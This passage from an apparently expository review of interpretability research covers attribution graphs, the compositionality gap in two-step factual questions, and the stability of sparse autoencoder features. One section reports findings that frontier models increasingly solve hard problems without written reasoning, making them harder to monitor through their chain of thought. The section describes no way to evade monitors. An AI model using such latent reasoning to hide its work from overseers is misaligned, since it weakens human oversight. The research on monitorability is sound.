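Early layers thus share much more than late ones, which fits the general set of heads that Zhang and colleagues found in the first layers of GPT-2 Small. But much of the early sharing is expected, because the prompts for each question type differ only in the name of the city, book character or other item, and features that respond to the words they share will recur. The low figure for authors may be partly an error. In 39.7% of cases, a shared feature received unrelated labels in the two graphs, probably because the rules handle literary names badly.

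Birardi and Paulo point out that when they edited all three kinds of group at once, question types with more shared influence tended to have higher success rates. The pattern disappears with the best combination for each pair, because questions about authors have the least shared influence and the highest success rate. Four question types are too few to establish whether shared influence and success rate are related.

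More importantly, every comparison is between two prompts of the same type. Like the reuse scores of Li and Subramani, the figures measure how consistently the model uses features within a task, not how much naming a capital has in common with naming an author. Birardi and Paulo have published their graphs, so someone could calculate the overlap between tasks without tracing new ones. High overlap in the middle layers would be better evidence for general two-step machinery than high overlap in the early layers, which shared words and grammar could explain.

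### Recurring patterns of connection

Tasks can also be compared by counting patterns in how features connect, ignoring what the features mean. Biologists call a small pattern that occurs more often than expected by chance a network motif. Lindsey and colleagues noticed one motif, the feedforward loop, in the Austin graph. In this loop, A influences C both directly and through B. For example, "Texas" promotes "Austin" directly and through the "say Austin" group.

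*applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* counts all patterns among three nodes in 99 public graphs from nine categories of prompt, including arithmetic, code and safety. In every case, feedforward loops were more common than in randomized graphs. Any two categories had similar average pattern profiles, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.998. The categories differed mainly in how strongly particular patterns stood out, and creative writing had the smallest excess of feedforward loops.

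This is weak evidence for shared wiring. The analysis comes from a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against heavy use of language models in writing. Influence in an attribution graph runs only forward, so 10 of the 16 possible patterns, those with a cycle or a two-way link, can't occur in any category. This alone makes the profiles similar. The post also reports that these patterns are much rarer in the attribution graphs than in the randomized graphs. If the randomized graphs had also run only forward, as they supposedly did, the patterns would have been absent from both. The randomized graphs therefore probably contained backward connections, which would exaggerate the excess of feedforward loops.

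We would learn little about primitives even from a sound result. A feedforward loop in a graph about Texas has the same shape as one in a graph of a refusal to help build a bomb, but the shape alone doesn't show what either loop computes. Two electronic circuits can likewise have the same layout but different components.

### Graphs of newer models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the method to open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and finds that the larger ones represent a planned word before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues had already found such planning by Claude 3.5 Haiku in about half of the poems they examined. Features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", became active at the end of the previous line. In a test on 25 random poems, injecting a different planned word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. A mechanism that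 works for arbitrary rhymes is a reasonable candidate for a new primitive, but a catalogue based on small models might not include it.

Larger models may also share more features across languages. Lindsey and colleagues measured how often the same features were active on a text and its translation, and found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in their smaller model. The difference between the models was especially large for English and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet.

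Reading an attribution graph now takes longer than computing one. For the Qwen-3 models, computing a graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two, after the researchers limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a Gemma 3 model that processes images and text, and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

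The tools are also becoming easier to obtain. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Their method still freezes attention, and they list tracing it as future work. Like Anthropic's original graphs, theirs would therefore not explain why the model attends where it does, which matters when a task depends on induction or binding.

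## Questions whose parts a model can answer but whose combination it cannot

Tracing a circuit or reading an attribution graph takes hours and covers one task or one prompt. Asking a model thousands of questions takes minutes, and the answers give indirect evidence about whether it reuses mechanisms. Suppose a model has a general mechanism for looking up a country's capital, which works whether the prompt names the country or another mechanism identifies it. If the model knows that Hamlet was prince of Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen, it should be able to name the capital of Hamlet's country. If it can't, something prevents the parts from combining. The Dallas and Austin graph showed one case in which the parts do combine.

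### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure in 2022. The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose single steps it gets right. The results in this table are invented:

| Two-step question | Intermediate answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Hamlet's country | Denmark | right | right | wrong |
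| Capital of the Eiffel Tower's country | France | right | right | right |
| Birth year of the author of *Frankenstein* | Mary Shelley | right | right | wrong |
| Birth country of the painter of the *Mona Lisa* | Leonardo | right | right | right |
| Element numbered by the faces of a cube | 6 | right | right | right |
| Headquarters of the maker of the Alphard | Toyota | wrong | right | wrong |
| Birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* | Martin Scorsese | right | wrong | right |

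The model gets both steps right for five questions but fails to combine them for two of those, so its gap is 2/5, or 40%. The last two rows don't count. In one of them, the *Cape Fear* row, the model gave the right birth year even though it couldn't recall it when asked about Scorsese directly, so it must have guessed or reached the answer another way.

Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but the gap between answering the parts and answering their combination persisted up to the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that size helped in later models. Averaged over four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters to 39% in one with 405 billion,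 although all of that improvement came before 70 billion. Written reasoning also seems to help. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons in writing before it answers.

The gap also depends on wording. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered all the single-step questions correctly, but its gap was 40% with one phrasing of the combined questions and 30% with another. The models typically stopped halfway, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Such an error suggests that the model completed the first step but not the second.

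### When the second step comes too late

One explanation is that the model completes the first step too late. Within a single token's computation, information only moves upward through the layers. Suppose a model can look up capitals only in layers 8 to 15. If the prompt contains the word "Denmark", its vector passes through all of those layers. If the model has to work out "Denmark" from "Hamlet" and finishes at layer 10, it can still find the capital in layers 11 to 15. If it finishes at layer 18, the layers that look up capitals have already run. Writing "Denmark" down solves the problem, because the word then enters at the first layer.

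Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They found that models often retrieved the intermediate entity but that later layers did not use it. When they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model could answer some questions it had got wrong. This suggests that the model had a working mechanism for the second step but in the wrong place, much as Merullo and colleagues suspected of the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium. The result is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the researchers searched for a pair of layers that worked. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models carry out the steps in the order of the layers.

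Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on invented facts, continuing long after the networks had memorized their training data. The networks eventually learned to combine facts, but failed to combine facts that had appeared in training only individually. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data to find out why the networks failed on these combinations.

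The experiment used 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. An eight-layer transformer was trained on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-step combinations built from 95% of the facts. We call these facts practised and the other 5% isolated. The table compares this standard network with a looped one, which runs the same four layers twice.

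| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

In the standard network, the outcome depends on whether the second fact is practised as a second step. By layer 5, the network has identified the intermediate entity, and the upper layers must then look up a fact about it. But when training presents a fact only on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look it up.

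Zhang and colleagues tested the first half of this account by replacing the intermediate entity's vector with one for the same entity from a different fact. This usually made the answer wrong early in training but usually did not later, and the change came as the network improved on new combinations. The network had therefore developed a representation of each entity that was shared across facts, which a reusable second step would need as input. For the second half, they showed that the upper layers do little more than apply a fixed linear map on single facts but do something more complicated on two-step questions.

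The standard network's lower layers can thus look up every fact, but its upper layers can look up only the practised ones. The gap comes from this incomplete second lookup mechanism, not from a missing primitive. Looping largely removes the gap because the second pass uses the same weights as the first. The benefit was smaller on natural-language facts from Wikidata, where looped networks scored 74–79% when only the second fact was isolated and 62–66% when both were.

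### Facts learned separately

Models already trained on ordinary text show a similar pattern. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts they had learned separately, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Zhang and colleagues' account could explain this difference. A natural fact probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, some of which required the model to use it as a second step, whereas fine-tuning presents an invented fact in isolation. If so, models should do better when the natural fact comes second than when it comes first. Failure with two invented facts would then be weak evidence about how a model combines facts it learned in pretraining.

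*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) controlled the pretraining data by training GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered at least 93% of single-step questions, but only about 1% of two-step questions about people whom the training data described only in single facts. Models with 124 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

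The researchers then added two-step statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend, to the training text for one group of people. With the best mixture of formats, accuracy on two-step questions rose to 76% for people in this group who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions, but stayed at 1% for people outside the group. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1% for both groups.

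The 76% accuracy may not show composition. The added text could have stated the birthday of a person's friend directly, so the model could have stored it as one more fact about that person. When the text always named the friend as well, accuracy was only 2%, which fits this explanation. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text produced associations with particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Because their models are small and related facts often occur together in ordinary text, the experiment doesn't show that larger models need a two-step example for every person or thing they know about.

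### Right answers without the intermediate step

A model can also answer combined questions correctly without combining the answers to their parts. Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers often solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of the computation to pieces they memorized in training. Such a model could succeed on familiar combinations and fail on new ones, even though each step is simple.

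Two-step factual questions are especially open to shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is a good guess for almost any question about an American actor. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may also have appeared together many times in a model's training data. The study therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. This removes one source of false successes, although researchers can only estimate what a training set contains if its developer has not published it.

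Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into tokens, to look for the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 3B on questions that it got right. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite was readable in the middle layers, before the Spanish answer. But the director's name never became readable when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director.

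Accuracy across tasks was only weakly related to how strongly the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.22). A better predictor was whether a single fixed shift could take the input vectors to the final-answer vectors. Where such a shift fitted well, the model tended to skip the intermediate answer. This suggests that a direct association can replace two steps, even when the model knows both.

The logit lens can miss information, as it did in some of Nadaf's experiments on function vectors. Khandelwal and Pavlick obtained similar results with another decoding method and with interventions on the activations, so the difference between tasks is probably real. But an intermediate answer that neither method detects could still exist in another form.

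### Two and three steps in current models

Earlier models' failures don't reliably predict what current models can do. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. The questions linked facts that rarely occur together, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-step questions right. The next table gives results for two newer models, with and without filler text (a count from 1 to 300) after the question.

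| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so answers that contained any were discarded. Greenblatt thought it less than 10% likely that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

The filler text is fixed, so it cannot contain intermediate answers. It gives the model more positions but no more layers, so it can't extend the longest chain of operations. It may help the model finish the first step sooner by spreading the work over several positions, which would fit the explanation that the second step often starts too late.

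A comparison between two tasks supports that explanation more directly. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to add two numerical facts, such as a person's age at death and the atomic number of an element, which it could look up at the same time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. For example, Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, so the answer is element 82, lead. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%. Most of the failures occur at the additional lookup, which can't begin until the sum is available.

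The difficulty seems to lie in recalling facts from the weights, because Opus 4.5 could follow long chains when the facts were in the prompt. When the prompt included tables of the possible answers to each step and repeated the problem, the model was perfect on two and three steps and more than 75% accurate on four. Each step then requires only matching and copying, which attention heads can do in many layers. Following a chain in the prompt still depends on training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens could not reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about birth years, even with all the facts in the prompt.

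Newer models can do much more without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured this by how long the problems take people to solve. Models such as GPT-5.5 solved about half of the problems that take a person three minutes, and the length of problem that models could solve at this rate had roughly doubled every year since 2019. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

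These results rule out the claim that current models can manage only one or two steps internally. They do not measure the compositionality gap, because the time a person needs doesn't show how many steps a model takes or whether each depends on the last. A model could recognize a familiar type of problem, or work on several parts in parallel. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reasoning without written steps improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. Architecture could matter because it determines how many operations a model can perform in sequence, but better prediction could come from better composition, more memorized associations, or both.

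### Two networks with the same answers

Behavioural tests can settle some claims about composition. If a model answers nearly every single step but few of the combinations, we can reject the claim that it can apply every one of its lookups to the output of any other mechanism. In Greenblatt's data, Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly but less than 31% of the two-step questions. If a model combines invented facts that never occurred together in its training, it can't have memorized the answer.

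But answers alone cannot show whether a model reuses its parts. A looped network uses the same lookup mechanism for both steps. Another network could know the same facts but store a complete second copy of them in its upper layers. The two would give the same answers to every two-step question, though the looped network's explanation would be much shorter in the earlier calculation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change a fact in the lower layers and check whether the second step changes too.

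### Negation and addition

Questions about facts test one form of a broader ability, called systematicity, to understand new arrangements of familiar parts. A person who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that systematicity depends on how a system represents the parts, and that correct behaviour alone cannot establish that a system has it.

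Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both behaviour and representations. They divided understanding negation into finding the negating word and finding its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". They gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten examples before each test sentence.

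| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Write out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each word as inside or outside | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Qwen wrote out the scope in 76% of cases but gave the scope's last word in only 33%. This resembles a compositionality gap, since picking the last item of a list is a simple operation. But the prompt gave no instructions, so the models may have failed to infer from the examples that they should give the last word. We can't tell from their behaviour whether this happened or whether they failed to combine the two operations.

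The researchers then extracted function vectors and task vectors from the examples and inserted them into prompts without examples. They used only sentences the model had got right with examples. For the negating word, the vectors restored about 90% of GPT-J's performance and 80% of Qwen's. For the scope, they restored only 0% to 50%, possibly because a scope usually has several words, which a single vector may not handle well. However, the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the task was to give only the last word.

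Whether a vector works is limited evidence about systematicity. A vector for finding "not" could succeed even if the procedure it selects doesn't consist of reusable parts. It could also fail because the model represents the task across several positions, as it seems to do for counting and chained tasks.

A model that used one general procedure for addition should do equally well on 4,567 + 12 and 12 + 4,567. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on all 64 combinations of number lengths from one to eight digits. The model tended to do better when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

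Sun also ranked the model's connections by how much each mattered for each combination of lengths, and compared the rankings. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the combinations fell into about five groups, with separate groups for problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. Within a group, the circuits shared many components and accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers grew, but accuracy could change abruptly between groups. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed one group, so the model probably uses some of the same parts for all of them.

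The differences in accuracy therefore match differences in how the model uses its parts, which the answers alone could not have shown. But this is only a correlation. Swapping the two numbers also moves every digit to a different place in the prompt, so the connections that fetch the digits could change even if the model adds them in the same way.

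## Whether the parts belong to the network or to the method

Sun's circuits for addition formed about five groups at one threshold and a single group at another. Li and Subramani's results also depended on the size of the parts they counted and on the attribution method. A catalogue of primitives could therefore describe the network itself, or partly reflect the methods researchers used to take it apart.

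### One activation, two descriptions

The same activation can be one special part or two general parts, depending on the directions we use to describe it. Suppose a network represents three properties of a word along three perpendicular directions:

| Word | French | Plural | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisians | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| baguette | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| noodles | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this basis, "noodles" consists of two general parts, plural and food, each of which also occurs in another word. The three words' activations also form a basis, because none of them is a combination of the other two. In that basis, "noodles" is a single part that neither of the other words uses. Both descriptions are exact and use three directions, but the parts of any two words have an intersection over union of 1/3 in the first basis and 0 in the second.

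We can't tell from these three activations which basis is better, but we might be able to from other evidence. "Bread" is a food but neither French nor plural, so its activation is (0, 0, 1). In the second basis, this is ½ noodles + ½ baguette − ½ Parisians, which is an unnatural description. How later layers use the activation is also evidence. If they respond to food on its own, weakening that response changes the model's behaviour on both "noodles" and "baguette". The first basis describes this as one change, and the second as two changes that happen to match.

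### What a sparse autoencoder prefers

Sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that supplied features in several earlier experiments, choose between such descriptions automatically. For an activation x, they compute:

f(x) = σ(W · x + b)

x̂ = D · f(x) + b′

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

W and b turn the activation into one number per feature, and σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of D has length 1 and gives the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number, plus a constant b′. The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes heavy use of features, with λ setting the balance. In the original version, S is the sum of the feature activations. The newer TopK version has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

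Both descriptions of "noodles" reconstruct it perfectly, so only the penalty differs. The two general features each have an activation of 1, so S = 2. The special feature has the direction (0, 0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41, so S = 1.41. Training therefore favours the special feature, although we built the example from the general features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates only one. With 30 colours and 30 shapes, the first dictionary would have 60 features and the second 900. Sparsity shortens the description of each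 activation, but a catalogue of primitives should give a short description of all the activations together.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues use "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. To test whether larger dictionaries approach such a list, they compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their "stitching" method inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information and now includes it twice, so the new feature has to replace an old one.

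They found features of both kinds. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features has one for "make sure", while the dictionary with 768 has no similar feature. The smaller dictionary reconstructed activations particularly badly on text where this feature was active. Small dictionaries therefore leave some features out, in addition to representing others imprecisely.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because many of their features can be divided. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-dictionary" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Many of these resembled features that a small dictionary finds directly in the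 network's activations.

This shows that "Einstein" need not be an atomic part just because a dictionary has a feature for it. The feature may still be more than the sum of the general ones, since the meta-dictionary explained 55% of the variation in the feature directions and some of the rest could be specific to Einstein.

### Different starting points

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on the same MLP block of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximise overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the direction it reads and the direction it writes each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about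 45° or less) to the corresponding direction of its partner.

Two dictionaries for the Pythia model shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For a Llama 3 8B dictionary with 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to words such as "the" in legal and formal text, while the most similar feature in another dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Longer training increased the agreement. Larger dictionaries agreed less, whereas we would expect them to agree more if size alone led to the network's true features.

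Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, which may be high partly because they compared only the directions that features write. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (at most 5%). Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

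Much of the instability seems to come from the kind of ambiguity in the "noodles" example. Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but as a group they occupy nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The dictionaries found the 80 almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided into directions in many ways and the division differed between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

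Both the network and the method affect stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although their automatically written descriptions could still score well. Stable features therefore reflect something the network acquired in training. However, on the same layer of the trained model, dictionaries with the older sparsity penalty had only 0.3% unstable features, though their reconstructions were less accurate. Training a TopK dictionary on up to ten billion tokens reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

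### Dictionaries designed to repeat

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove the variation that comes from the autoencoder itself. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same features, with almost the same activations on every input, apart from the features' order and sign.

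Nelson and colleagues proved that two autoencoders can have identical dictionaries and reconstruct the data equally well but still activate different features on the same input. If both dictionaries contain all six directions from the "noodles" example, one encoder could activate the plural and food features for that word, and the other could activate the special feature.

The paper makes three changes to the TopK autoencoder. Features can have negative activations, a new penalty discourages overlap between features that are likely to be active together, and the encoder refines its output over five steps. The paper also proves that an autoencoder is nearly identifiable if its reconstruction is accurate, the features it uses together are almost perpendicular, and the data are varied enough. The next table shows how much the active features of two runs overlapped, measured as intersection over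 union.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With all three changes | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The full method solved the problem on artificial data, but on the language model it was slightly less repeatable than the standard autoencoder. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the more complicated encoder. The artificial data was built from a true dictionary, and Pythia's activations may not have one, which could also explain the result.

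A perfectly repeatable method could still be wrong, because it could make the same arbitrary choice every time. For example, a sparsity penalty would push an autoencoder towards the special "noodles" feature from any starting point. Agreement can also come merely from a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helps explain why other researchers found such good matches between its layers.

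### Several algorithms for one behaviour

Even if everyone agrees to use neurons as the units, many explanations can fit the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

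They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and then interpreted the neurons as logical operations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Next, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found matching neurons for both algorithms, in a total of 159 different placements.

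The same neuron can count as different building blocks, depending on how we read its activation. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as true, and AND if we count only 2 as true. We can also write XOR in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Catalogues based on these two explanations would list different primitives.

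As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when a network had to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four. Language models may therefore have fewer interpretations, since they perform far more tasks on far more varied inputs. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer. Still, the problem can persist on more realistic tasks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits.

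Sun and Toneva, whose 600 models for checking lists came up earlier, avoid choosing an explanation. They ask whether two models share one without saying what it is:

1. Make a variant of model 1 by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
2. Check whether model 1's activations are more similar to those of the variant or to those of model 2.
3. Do the same starting from model 2, and repeat with new variants.

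If the two models use the same algorithm, each should resemble its own variant more closely only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each always resembles its own variant more closely, the score is 0. Four of the six hand-written programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. Pairs of models scored 0.43 on average when they came from different sorting programs, and 0.01 when one came from a sorting program and the other from a duplicate-finding program.

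In a comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models on name completion, pairs from the same family had average scores of 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. However, models in one family share a design and training text, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The method still depends on a choice of units, because someone has to find a circuit before altering what lies outside it.

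### Dividing the weights

Sparse autoencoders describe activations, but the weights determine what the network does with them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into simpler vectors that add up to the original. The network should need as few of these components as possible for each input. A component can span several neurons, heads or layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps these goals but changes how it estimates which components the network needs for an input.

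Bushnaq and colleagues extended this approach to the small language model in which attention to the previous token was spread across heads. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 205 were necessary at an average position. The model has to work with any combination of the unnecessary pieces removed, so during training the researchers searched for the removals that did the most damage.

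This requirement makes the tool less likely to produce specialised parts that the network doesn't have. Suppose the tool split one "food" mechanism into copies for noodles, baguettes and bread, and marked only the relevant copy as necessary for each word. Leaving the other copies in place would then make the food signal about three times too strong. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

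Many of the pieces have recognizable roles. One is active on forms of "to be", and another on the word "it". Together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". The researchers also rewrote some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions.

In one of their comparisons, the parts clearly belong to the method. They trained some transcoders to preserve the model's output while each one received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. With those inputs, the best of these transcoders increased the model's prediction loss by 0.32. When the transcoders received the original activations instead, the increase was between 1.6 and 2.2. The transcoders had evidently learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLP blocks. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less sensitive to the change, and the weight pieces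 were about equally accurate with either input.

However, the weight pieces are not very repeatable. Each piece is defined by two vectors, whose average similarity to their best matches from another run was 0.48 and 0.52, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be "an entire space" of equally faithful decompositions. The pieces are also only approximately faithful. With only the necessary pieces in place, the model predicted text about as well as it had after roughly a tenth of its training. When the search for harmful removals ran eight times as long, the removals it found made the output almost unrelated to the original.

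### Realists, pragmatists and sceptics

Realists hold that a network has definite mechanisms and that better tools will converge on them. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two autoencoders suggest different mechanisms, both cannot be correct. The GPT-2 dictionaries partly support realism, because about half of the features reappear nearly every time and carry most of the information. Induction is better evidence. Elhage and colleagues found it in the weights of attention heads, Huang and colleagues recovered it by pruning a transformer into a program, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that others found it in a toy model by dividing the weights. Such different tools would be unlikely to produce the same mechanism if it came from the tools rather than the networks.

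Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share the same bias, so some of the stable features in sparse dictionaries could come from the method rather than the network. There is also little sign of convergence beyond the stable features, since larger dictionaries agree less and dividing the weights gives different pieces each time.

Pragmatists think the right unit depends on the question. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and use the one that suits their task, and Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This would explain why very different units can be equally useful, as small hand-picked groups and large automatic ones were in Birardi and Paulo's experiments with state capitals. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian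 and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Two descriptions of "noodles" can also both be correct, which limits the realist argument about conflicting mechanisms.

Pragmatists can still have objective grounds for preferring one set of primitives to another. A catalogue of primitives is supposed to explain many tasks briefly, so researchers can rank different sets by comparing description lengths, as discussed earlier. They have not yet done this for a language model.

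Sceptics hold that researchers partly create reuse, or its absence, when they choose the units. In the "noodles" example, the overlap between words fell from 1/3 to 0 without any change to the network. Overlap is almost inevitable with large units, such as the MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's circuits, and unlikely with very small ones, though grouping small units by hand can restore it. Even near-decomposability depends on where we draw the boundaries between parts. Meaningful labels don't prove that the units belong to the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that dictionaries whose features barely move from their random starting directions score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

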